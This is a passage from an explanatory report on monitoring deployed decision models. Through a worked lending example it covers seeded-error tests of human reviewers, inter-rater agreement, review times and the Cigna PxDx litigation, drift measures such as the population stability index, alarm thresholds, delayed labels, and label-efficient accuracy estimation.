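Tests can also become less informative as scores improve. Over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 because more screeners scored close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images, and it is unclear from the study which. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

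### When errors are rare

People are less likely to find something they seldom encounter, which researchers call the prevalence effect. It is one reason airports plant fake threats, since a screener may never see a real bomb. If a model's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the same reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The lender should therefore measure the catch rate again after any large improvement in the model.

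The same effect can distort the test. Adding 50 seeded errors to the 2,000 uncertain files raises the share of wrong decisions from 12% to about 14%, which reviewers would hardly notice. But the 160 files drawn at random from the more certain applications contain only about three errors. Adding 20 seeded errors would raise the share from 2% to 13%, and the lender would be measuring how reviewers perform when errors are common. For that group, the lender should either add one or two seeded errors a month and accept that a useful estimate will take years, or rely on full rechecks.

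Attention also falls during a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, reports that performance on tasks with rare targets often drops within the first 30 minutes. One study of airport screeners found a drop after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. A loan officer's work is more varied than screening bags, so the lender shouldn't simply copy that interval. It could spread seeded errors across the day and check whether reviewers miss more of them in the last hour.

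Reviewers who know about the tests may pay more attention, which is good if it lasts. The lender should tell staff that it plants errors, without saying when, and keep planting them. If it tested only in the week before an audit, it would learn only how reviewers performed that week.

Instant feedback carries a less obvious risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. Similarly, a reviewer could come to assume that a decision is correct once told that the file is not a test. Covert tests reduce that risk at airports. The lender could hold back its feedback until the end of the week, so that reviewers can't use it to decide the current file.

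### Blind second review

A second reviewer who sees none of the earlier answers can settle disagreements between the first reviewer and the model. Comparing the two reviewers' answers also shows how consistent reviewers are, provided that the first reviewer didn't see the model's answer either. Two reviewers who both accept whatever the model recommends will always agree, even if neither has checked the case.

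The simplest result is the share of files on which the two agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 100 applications:

| | Second reviewer grants | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer grants | 82 | 8 |
| First reviewer refuses | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 files, which sounds good. But each grants 90% of applications, so if they had decided at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 (81 grants and one refusal). A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

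kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is so low because, as the table shows, the second reviewer would have refused only two of the ten applicants the first reviewer refused. For most of those ten, the outcome depended on which reviewer handled the file.

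Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If each reviewer had granted half the applications, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. An organisation should report the full table alongside kappa and be wary of comparing kappa between teams that handle different kinds of cases.

Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are right. On each of the 16 files where they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they average at least eight errors each per 100 files. The table doesn't show how many more they made, because both could be wrong about any of the other 84, for example if they relied on the same faulty income figure. Second review is most useful for finding unclear instructions and choosing which files to recheck in full.

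### Time per case

Review software usually records when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided it, so review time is the easiest evidence to collect. It is most useful as a minimum. If reading a payslip and three bank statements takes at least four minutes, a reviewer who confirmed a refusal in 20 seconds did not read them. The minimum has to fit the task, since a reviewer can confirm that a photograph shows a person driving much faster than they can judge whether the driver broke the law.

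A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the file open while away. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 15 minutes could come from half the files taking 29 minutes and half taking one. The lender should therefore look at the spread of times, and look separately at files where the reviewer agreed with the model.

Records of what the reviewer opened are more informative. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in drafts of company financial figures and limited how many lines of the original bank statement an AI checker could look up. The checker caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These percentages don't carry over to people, but a person also can't find an error that only the bank statement reveals without opening it.

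### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over review times concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PxDx process checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the treatment. Claims that don't match go to a company doctor, who signs off the refusal to pay. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents it had reviewed with The Capitol Forum. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

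Patients sued, and Cigna disputes their account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allows part of the case to proceed but does not decide who is right. It assumes that the patients' allegations are true, as the law requires at that stage. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge held that this promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also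 wrote that, on the alleged facts, doctors could not even oversee the process at 1.2 seconds a claim. But he dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six patients from the rest of the case because the evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving them until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can cover other patients.

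No one disputes that Cigna's doctors signed off refusals that PxDx had identified, but how long they spent and whether that broke the law remain contested. Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. A simple rule can be correct without anyone checking it, and a former executive who helped design PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

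Appeals also provide some evidence of whether the refusals were correct, but not enough to settle the question. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that appeals overturned about 80% of the refusals that customers challenged. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If both figures applied to the 300,000 claims, appeals would have reversed 12,000 refusals, or 4%, and left 285,000 untested. Some of those 12,000 refusals may have been reasonable given the original paperwork, because patients can add information when they appeal. Fully rechecking a random sample of the refusals would have shown roughly what share were wrong, which can't be determined from the time records or the appeals.

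### Side effects of measuring reviewers

**Targets for the override rate** do more harm than the rate's other weaknesses. Suppose a manager thinks Reviewer A's 3% is too low and asks for 5%. If A makes the extra 200 overrides by picking at random from the files they had accepted, they will correct about four errors and create about 196. If the target is a maximum, reviewers who have reached it will let errors through. It is better to set no target and to treat an unexpected change in the rate as a reason to recheck some files, both overridden and accepted.

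Reviewers may game these measures by warning each other about seeded files, reversing anything doubtful to avoid missing an error, or leaving files open so that they seem to have spent longer on them. The lender can counter the warnings by replacing seeded files regularly, as the airport did with at least 10% of its images each year. Scoring wrongful reversals as well as missed errors removes the reward for reversing everything, and keeping time out of performance ratings removes the reason to pad it. The lender should also compare the catch rate on seeded errors with the rate from full rechecks of real files. If only the seeded rate keeps rising, reviewers are probably getting better at spotting seeded errors but not real ones.

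**Staff surveillance** is harder to avoid, because the records that reveal reviews done in name only also track each employee minute by minute. Using these records to monitor staff can also encourage such reviews. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, which could easily be read as an instruction to go faster. The lender should tell its reviewers what it records and why, report results for the team by default, and delete individual timings once they are no longer needed.

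It should also wait for enough evidence before a score affects anyone's job. In the last six months that Buser and colleagues studied, 82% of the airport's screeners had not seen enough planted images for their scores to reach the recommended reliability of 0.8. A reviewer with a low score after ten or twenty seeded errors may have been unlucky, so the sensible first response is to go through the missed files with the reviewer and ask what information would have revealed the error.

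## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs

Measuring reviewers' accuracy is slow because someone has to establish the right answer for each case. Drift in a model's inputs and outputs is easier to track, since the lender already holds every application and decision. To monitor it, the lender has to choose, in order, a baseline, a time window, the features and outputs to watch, the subgroups, a measure of change and an alarm threshold.

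### The baseline and the time window

Suppose the lender sorts applications into four bands by the model's risk score. In the baseline period, the first three months of service, 40% of applications fall in the lowest-risk band, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the highest-risk band.

The baseline should come from a period when the model worked acceptably, which the lender can confirm by fully rechecking a sample of decisions from those months. If the income feed was already broken then, broken data would count as normal, and repairing the feed would set off an alarm. The data used to build the model is usually a worse baseline because developers often clean it in ways that nobody cleans live applications, so differences would appear on the first day even if the applicant population had not changed.

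A baseline that moves forward every month can hide slow drift. Suppose the lowest-risk band loses one percentage point of applications a month, half to each of the two riskiest bands. No month looks very different from the one before, but after ten months the shares are 30, 30, 25 and 15%, and the riskiest band has grown by half. Only a comparison with the original three months would show this.

A fixed baseline doesn't account for seasonal changes. If it covers January to March and more people borrow before Christmas, the alarm may go off every December. Once the lender has a year of data, it can keep the fixed baseline and add a comparison with the same month a year earlier.

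The time window is the period over which the lender groups applications for one comparison. If the window is too short, chance variation can obscure real changes. The lender receives about 330 applications a day, so the riskiest band's share would vary between about 7% and 13% on most days even if nothing had changed. Over a month, it would stay between 9.4% and 10.6%. But a longer window makes brief faults harder to detect. If the income feed sends zeros for one day, the fault affects all of that day's applications but only 3% of the month's. The lender could check for missing and impossible values daily, and compare the mix of applicants weekly and monthly.

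### Features, outputs and subgroups

Outputs are a good place to start monitoring, because a fault almost anywhere earlier in the system can change them. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industrial technology. Teams in six of the seven groups tracked their models' predictions, usually as their main signal. For the lender, the outputs would include the share of applications in each band, the share granted and the share sent to reviewers.

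Monitoring only a model's outputs can miss changes in its inputs that cancel each other out. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe two features that shift at once, one making applicants look riskier and the other making them look safer. The average predicted risk stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at that average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

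The lender should check inputs for missing and invalid values first, because data problems were the most common kind of failure described in Leest and colleagues' focus groups. One team found after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another noticed that its model was handling far fewer cases than usual and traced the drop to a feature that was arriving empty. The lender should measure features as the model receives them, because a stored table can be correct while the connection that delivers it to the model fails.

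A feature can also change even though the applicants haven't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new credit company enters the market and checks everyone for marketing, every potential customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. A drift measure can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, so someone has to investigate the cause.

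Checking features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. The shares of renters and self-employed applicants could both stay the same while self-employed renters became twice as common. The lender could also monitor a few combinations that matter to its decisions, or use a method that examines many features together, though that method may not show which features changed.

Totals can hide drift in a small group, just as they can hide errors. If the riskiest band's share rises from 10% to 40% among the lender's 500 disabled applicants and stays the same for everyone else, the overall share rises only to 11.5%. Teams in four of the seven focus groups therefore tracked subgroups such as countries or types of customer. But dividing applicants too finely causes false alarms, because a group of 20 people a month will seem to change constantly.

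### The population stability index

Banks most often measure this kind of change with the population stability index. It compares the share of cases in each band now with the share in the baseline:

index = Σ (current share − baseline share) · ln(current share / baseline share)

The sum runs over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. An index of zero means the shares are identical. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total.

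| Band | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Riskiest | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.060** |

By convention, an index below 0.1 requires no action, so the lender would do nothing. But the riskiest band now contains 1,500 applications a month instead of 1,000. If the lender refuses everyone in that band, it is refusing 500 more people a month.

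The index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, which can happen when the application form gains a new answer. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula that leaves out any band that is currently empty. This keeps the result finite, but a band that empties then adds nothing to the index. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* (Haas and Sibbald) offers a related measure designed to be numerically stable.

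### Where the customary thresholds come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the population stability index's name and thresholds to Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these thresholds from the size of a harmful change or from the variation expected by chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise notes that people use them without considering the rates of false and missed alarms.

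How much the index varies by chance depends on the number of cases and bands. With the lender's 10,000 applications and four bands, chance alone would push the index above about 0.0008 in only 5% of months. The lender's 0.06 is far too large to attribute to chance, even though it falls below the customary threshold.

The same thresholds cause false alarms in small portfolios. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal bands, all drawn from an unchanged population. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples, so a bank following the custom would often consider rebuilding a sound model.

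The researchers also argue that the thresholds miss real changes in large samples. When they simulated a population whose true index was 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples of 500 split into ten bands. This is weaker evidence against the custom, because Lewis's scale calls for investigating a change of that size, not rebuilding the model. The thresholds have no statistical support, but a bank can still use them as a rough scale if it has plenty of cases and looks at each band separately.

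### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and overlap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares running totals. From the lowest-risk band upwards, the lender's baseline totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100%, and its current totals are 30, 60, 85 and 100%. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two, which is ten percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the population had not changed. With 10,000 applications, the p-value is practically zero.

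The test suits quantities with a natural order, such as income, and works on the raw values without grouping them into bands. It does not suit categories such as branch, online and phone applications, because the running totals would depend on the arbitrary order of the categories.

The test's main weakness is that almost any change becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, because chance variation shrinks as the sample grows. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which 50% of customers in the baseline are men, compared with 50.5% in a later sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The proportion of men probably has changed, but half a percentage point is very unlikely to matter.

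A distance measure shows how large a change is, whatever the sample size. One of the simplest subtracts the overlap from 100%, where the overlap is the sum, across all bands, of the smaller of the baseline and current shares. The lender's overlap is 30 + 30 + 20 + 10, or 90%, so the distance is 10%. This means at least a tenth of applicants would have to change bands to turn the old mix into the new one. The measure also works for categories with no order, and it is easy to explain to a manager.

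However, overlap does not account for chance. In a sample of 50 people spread over ten equal bands, it would average only about 83% even if the population had not changed. The lender can deal with this by drawing thousands of random samples of the right size from the baseline shares, calculating the overlap for each, and checking how often chance produces an overlap as low as the observed one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is simpler for small samples of ordered data, but overlap is more useful for large samples or unordered categories.

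Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss two other measures. One divides each band's change by the standard deviation of a single case and averages the results, giving more weight to larger bands. The researchers suggest treating values above 0.1 as important, which is another rule of thumb. The other takes the largest change in any band relative to its original size. The lender's data give different answers depending on the measure:

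| Measure | Lender's result | Usual or suggested threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.06 | 0.1 | No |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | p-value near zero | 5% | Yes |
| Overlap | 90% | None | Lender must decide |
| Weighted effect size | 0.12 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Largest relative change | 50% | None | Lender must decide |

If the lender cares most about growth in the riskiest band, the largest relative change shows it most directly. But that measure exaggerates changes in tiny bands, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of applications counts as a 100% increase.

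### Alarm thresholds and repeated tests

Suppose the model uses 40 features, and the lender tests each of them every week at the 5% significance level. By definition, 5% of tests on unchanged data will set off an alarm. The lender should therefore expect two false alarms a week, or 104 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Testing every feature separately for five groups of applicants would raise the average to ten a week. Staff who find nothing wrong week after week will probably stop investigating.

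The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.125% per feature, the lender would have a false alarm in at most about one week in 20. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With about 2,300 applications a week, the share of renters would have to move by 3.4 percentage points, instead of 2.0, to set off an alarm. This loss of sensitivity matters little to a lender that plans to investigate only when renters pass 60% of applicants, ten points above the baseline.

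The correction limits false alarms due to chance, but not alarms about real changes that don't matter. To limit those, the lender also needs to ignore changes too small to affect its business. For example, it could require the share of renters to move by at least five points before raising an alarm.

Potgieter and colleagues build a minimum size of change into the test. The user sets a tolerable change for each band, and the method classifies the data as acceptable, in need of closer monitoring, or different enough to justify rebuilding the model. However, their suggested tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 customers in 20 equal bands, a shift equivalent to about 31 people in each band of 500 is enough for the most serious rating. This brings back much of the large-sample problem, so an organisation with many cases should base the tolerance on the size of change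 that would harm someone.

Knowledge of the business can help set that limit. One team in Leest and colleagues' study expected about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive, and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with the population or the model. The lender can also test a proposed threshold on last year's data. The threshold is too sensitive if it would have raised 30 false alarms, and not sensitive enough if it would have missed a known data fault. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing a threshold on a later period than the one used to set it, and checking some cases that set off no alarm.

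### Drift and wrong decisions

Even a well-chosen alarm for inputs and outputs doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the third band is the 20% of applications that the lender's model is least certain about. As before, the model is wrong on 12% of those applications and 2% of the others.

| Situation | Share in each band | Stability index | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 0 | 400 |
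| Gradual shift described above | 30, 30, 25, 15% | 0.06 | 450 |
| Second and riskiest bands swap sizes | 40, 10, 20, 30% | 0.44 | 400 |
| Error rate doubles in the lowest-risk band | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 0 | 480 |

The gradual shift falls below the usual threshold but adds 50 wrong decisions, which cost £25,000 a month before any review. The increase comes entirely from growth in the uncertain third band, not the riskiest one. If the lender reviews that whole band, the shift also sends 500 more files a month to reviewers who have room for 40.

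The swap produces an index of 0.44, well into the range where Lewis's scale suggests rebuilding the model. But the model is equally accurate in the two bands, so the number of errors stays the same and a new model might not help. The lender would still want to know about the swap, because far more of its applicants are now high-risk.

The last row shows concept drift, which could happen if rents rose and the application form did not include rent. The model would make 80 more wrong decisions a month, but no measure of inputs or outputs would change.

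### How often alarms match real losses

There is little evidence on how often drift alarms coincide with real losses of accuracy. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained models on several datasets, including records of US defendants and German borrowers, then added random noise to the features and compared the models' performance with the results of several monitoring methods. In the defendant data, a detector that checked one feature at a time missed a subtle change in age, although the model's false positive rate had risen.

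The result shows that a common kind of detector can miss a harmful change. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers added the noise themselves in all but one of the datasets and made some of it strong enough to reduce performance substantially. In practice, an organisation doesn't know in advance whether anything has changed.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining four checks and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. To reduce false alarms, a team in Leest and colleagues' study acted only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in predictions. Suppose each check catches 80% of real problems and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others. Acting on an alarm from any of the four checks would catch nearly all real problems but cause a false alarm 19% of the time. Requiring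 two particular checks to agree would cut false alarms to 0.25% but catch only 64% of real problems. The lender could require two checks to agree for features with little effect on decisions, and act on any single alarm about the income feed.

The lender can also measure how well its own alarms match real losses in accuracy. An expert could fully recheck 200 decisions after each alarm, and 200 in each of a few randomly chosen weeks without one. A sample that size would usually reveal a rise in the error rate from 4% to 10%, but not to 5%. After a year or two, the lender would know roughly how many alarms coincided with large losses and how many large losses occurred without an alarm.

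### What practitioners do and lack

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues focuses on generative AI and draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report therefore describes what experts find difficult about monitoring, but it doesn't measure how often organisations monitor well or badly.

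The participants were still asking basic questions, such as how to establish a performance baseline and how large a departure from it should trigger a review or correction. They had not agreed on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also lacked good sets of correct answers for measuring performance after launch.

Naveed and colleagues looked for published methods and tools in academic databases, a preprint server and Google. They kept 60 of 7,186 results and found 34 more sources by following citations. They left out methods that nobody had developed or used in practice. Even so, only nine of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool evaluated it in live use. Another 24 tested it on stored data or in controlled settings, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Most of those 45 were vendors' websites, which rarely contain formal evaluations,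 but a buyer still can't tell from such a page whether the product finds real problems.

The review also found that software usually computes the measures and sends the alerts, while people choose what to monitor and do much of the work of setting baselines and thresholds. Fifteen sources reported trouble with thresholds or with too many poor alerts. Nineteen offered partial remedies, mainly statistical tests and thresholds that adjust over time, but repeated and false alerts remained unsolved.

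Shifts in the data are hard to interpret partly because normal business also causes them. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the measures "naturally go up or down." Teams often asked analysts whether a marketing campaign or supply problem explained a shift, because they had no systematic record of such events. The lender could keep a simple dated log of advertising campaigns, changes to the form and interest rate announcements, and check it whenever an alarm goes off. The study's findings come from what practitioners said in discussion, and the researchers did not inspect their dashboards or alerts.

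Missing labels were a problem in 15 of Naveed and colleagues' 94 sources, and eight offered partial solutions, such as using other signals to estimate performance. Changes in features and predictions were among the things monitored most often, but only two sources monitored concept drift.

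## Tracking accuracy when correct answers arrive late or never

To know how accurate its model is now, the lender needs correct answers for recent decisions. Repayment is a poor source because the answers take a year to arrive and never arrive for applicants the lender refused. The lender's own actions can also change whether a borrower repays.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

If a faulty update in January raises the model's wrong decisions from 400 to 600 a month, a lender that relies on repayment to measure accuracy will not have full results for January's loans until the following January. By then, the fault will have cost £1.2 million. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm based on accuracy went off soon after a simulated mental-health model began to fail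 when labels were instant. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

Partial results can mislead too. A lender may see a default after three missed payments, but it can confirm full repayment only after twelve months. If it evaluated January's loans in June using only those with a known outcome, nearly all of them would be defaults. It should compare loans of the same age, for example by checking what share of January borrowers had missed three payments by June, this year and last year.

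Missing outcomes can make a worse model look better. Suppose a lender's model wrongly approves 200 applicants, all of whom default, and wrongly refuses another 200. An update then makes the model stricter, so that wrongful approvals fall to 100 and wrongful refusals rise to 400. Total errors have risen from 400 to 500, but the repayment records show only that defaults have halved. The lender could estimate wrongful refusals by granting a few randomly chosen loans that the model would refuse. However, it would lose money on some of them and leave those borrowers with debts they can't repay.

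Interventions also distort the records. Suppose another model predicts which borrowers will default, and staff phone them to arrange smaller instalments. Of 100 borrowers it flags, 60 would default without a call, and the calls prevent 30 of those defaults. The records show 30 defaults, so the model appears to have been right half as often as it was. If the lender retrained it on these records, it would underestimate the risk of such borrowers defaulting without a call. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where an AI's recommendation may change what happens to the patient. The lender should at least record who received a call, and it could leave a few flagged borrowers uncalled for comparison, though a hospital could rarely justify doing that with patients.

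Some organisations use a stand-in for the missing answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and the hospital compares them with its imaging AI's answers. Errors in the stand-in look like errors in the imaging AI. If the imaging AI is wrong in 4% of cases, the stand-in is wrong in 3%, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are unrelated, the two will disagree in about 6.8% of cases. If the stand-in gets worse, they will disagree more often, and the imaging AI will seem to have drifted.

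### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct solution is to fully recheck a random sample of recent decisions, including refusals. The results arrive in days, and later events cannot change them. The main question is how many files the lender needs to recheck.

Suppose it wants to detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The sample size is approximately

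n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate in a one-sided test, which here looks only for a rise, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a rise from 4% to 6%, n is about 680. On average, 680 files would contain 27 errors before the rise and 41 after it, so the lender could set its alarm at 36 errors.

Small changes take more files to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference in error rates. Detecting a rise to 8% takes about 190 files, but detecting a rise to 5% takes about 2,560. If a full recheck costs £40, five times as much as an ordinary review, the 680 rechecks needed to detect a rise to 6% cost £27,200. That is a lot to spend each month, but an undetected rise to 6% costs the lender £100,000 a month.

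The formula assumes that the lender knows the old error rate exactly. If the lender has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 1,470 files from each period. It should therefore recheck a large sample from the baseline period, which it only has to do once.

An overall sample can also miss changes that cancel out. In the earlier example of concept drift, fewer errors among homeowners offset the extra errors among renters, so no overall sample, however large, would show a rise in the error rate. The lender would need about 680 files from renters alone to detect the increase among them.

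Experts can also be out of date. If rents have risen and the file contains nothing about rent, an expert may approve the same unaffordable loans as the model. Repayment records would eventually show this, so the lender should still compare its rechecks with those records once they arrive.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based estimation needs no new labels. If the model gives its chosen answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 on three files, the expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30, or 0.42. Adding up these error probabilities over a month estimates the number of wrong decisions.

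The method can detect harmful data drift that an input measure would understate. When the lender's mix of applicants shifted gradually, errors rose from 400 to 450, but the population stability index stayed below its usual threshold. If the model were calibrated, its average confidence would be 88% on the uncertain files and 98% on the rest, so having 2,500 uncertain files instead of 2,000 would also raise the method's estimate of errors from 400 to 450.

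The estimate fails when calibration drifts. Suppose errors among the 8,000 more certain applications rise from 2% to 6%, but the model's scores stay the same. The true total rises from 400 to 720, while the estimate stays at 400. More unlabelled data would not help, because nothing in the applications or scores has changed. As *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) explains, the same unlabelled data can fit different error rates, so any estimate depends on an assumption about what kind of change has occurred.

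Under concept drift, according to Solozobov, confidence-based estimates typically overstate the model's accuracy. Solozobov also cites *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) for the conclusion that all such estimates will eventually fail under this drift. Two of those researchers work for NannyML, which makes software for this kind of monitoring, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

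Solozobov tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 card transactions, simulating periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. The signals detected every case of data drift and mixed drift that Solozobov introduced, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a reason to cause that kind of drift by making their transactions look legitimate.

Even without such extreme changes, the estimates may be too rough for the lender. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to find three conditions on chest X-rays. Estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from the same dataset, but by about five points on images from other datasets. An error of five points would hide the lender's rise from 4% to 6%. All the methods also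 performed poorly when the researchers changed the share of patients who had the condition. For the lender, this would be like a change in the share of creditworthy applicants.

Better calibration helps with some of this. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adjusts confidence separately for each class of answer, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. The tool reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. The lender could similarly calibrate grants and refusals separately. But the tool learns its adjustments from old labelled cases, so it cannot correct for a change in how applications relate to correct answers.

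A confidence-based estimate is still useful as an early warning because it takes almost no computation. The lender should recheck some files if the estimate rises, but it still needs its random sample if the estimate stays flat.

### Correcting an automatic estimate

Prediction-powered inference combines an easily obtained estimate from all cases with a correction from a few labelled ones. Suppose the lender has another model decide all 10,000 applications and uses its decisions as provisional labels. Judged against these labels, the lender's model is wrong on 4.0% of applications.

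Experts then fully recheck a random 1,000 files and find the lender's model wrong on 49, or 4.9%. The provisional labels show only 34 errors on the same files, or 3.4%, so they understate the error rate by 1.5 points. Adding this difference to the provisional estimate of 4.0% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%.

The rechecks alone would have given an error rate of 4.9%. The corrected figure is higher because the provisional error rate was lower in the sample than among all applications, which suggests that the sample contained slightly easier applications by chance. Using all 10,000 applications partly corrects for this difference.

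Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to monitoring. Their estimate includes a weight, η, for the provisional labels:

estimate = expert rate in sample + η · (provisional rate in all cases − provisional rate in sample)

With η = 1, this gives 4.9% + (4.0% − 3.4%), or 5.5%. Setting η = 0 ignores the provisional labels and gives 4.9%. The estimate is correct on average for any η, however bad the provisional labels are, if the lender sets η before seeing the new data. The labelled files must also be a random sample of current cases, which rules out year-old repayment results.

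The reduction in rechecks depends on how well the provisional labels identify the model's real errors. If the correlation between provisional and real errors is 0.7, the lender needs roughly half as many rechecks for the same precision. If it is 0.3, the number of rechecks falls by less than a tenth. Another model trained on the same data may make the same mistakes as the lender's model, which would bring the correlation closer to 0.3.

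### Checking every day

The sample of 680 files allows for one test at the end. If the lender runs a new test each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Repeating an ordinary test each day as files accumulate also causes too many false alarms. In simulations reported in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), uncorrected repeated testing greatly exceeded the intended false alarm rate, while the best corrected methods came close to it.

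A sequential test lets the lender check after every file. One simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. Each time an expert rechecks a randomly chosen file, the lender multiplies the score by 1.5 if the model was wrong and by about 0.979 if it was right. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 6% error rate divided by its probability at a 4% error rate (6/4 = 1.5 and 94/96 ≈ 0.979).

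If the true error rate is 4%, the average factor is 0.04 · 1.5 + 0.96 · 0.979, or 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The lender raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20 as long as the error rate stays at 4% or lower, no matter how often the lender checks the score or when it decides to stop. This guarantee requires random selection and correct rechecks.

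The table compares this test with a planned sample. All figures are approximate, and those for the sequential test apply only if the error rate has already risen when the test starts.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Files in a planned sample with 80% power | Average files before the sequential alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,560 | 11,700 |
| 6% | 680 | 700 |
| 8% | 190 | 240 |
| 10% | 90 | 150 |

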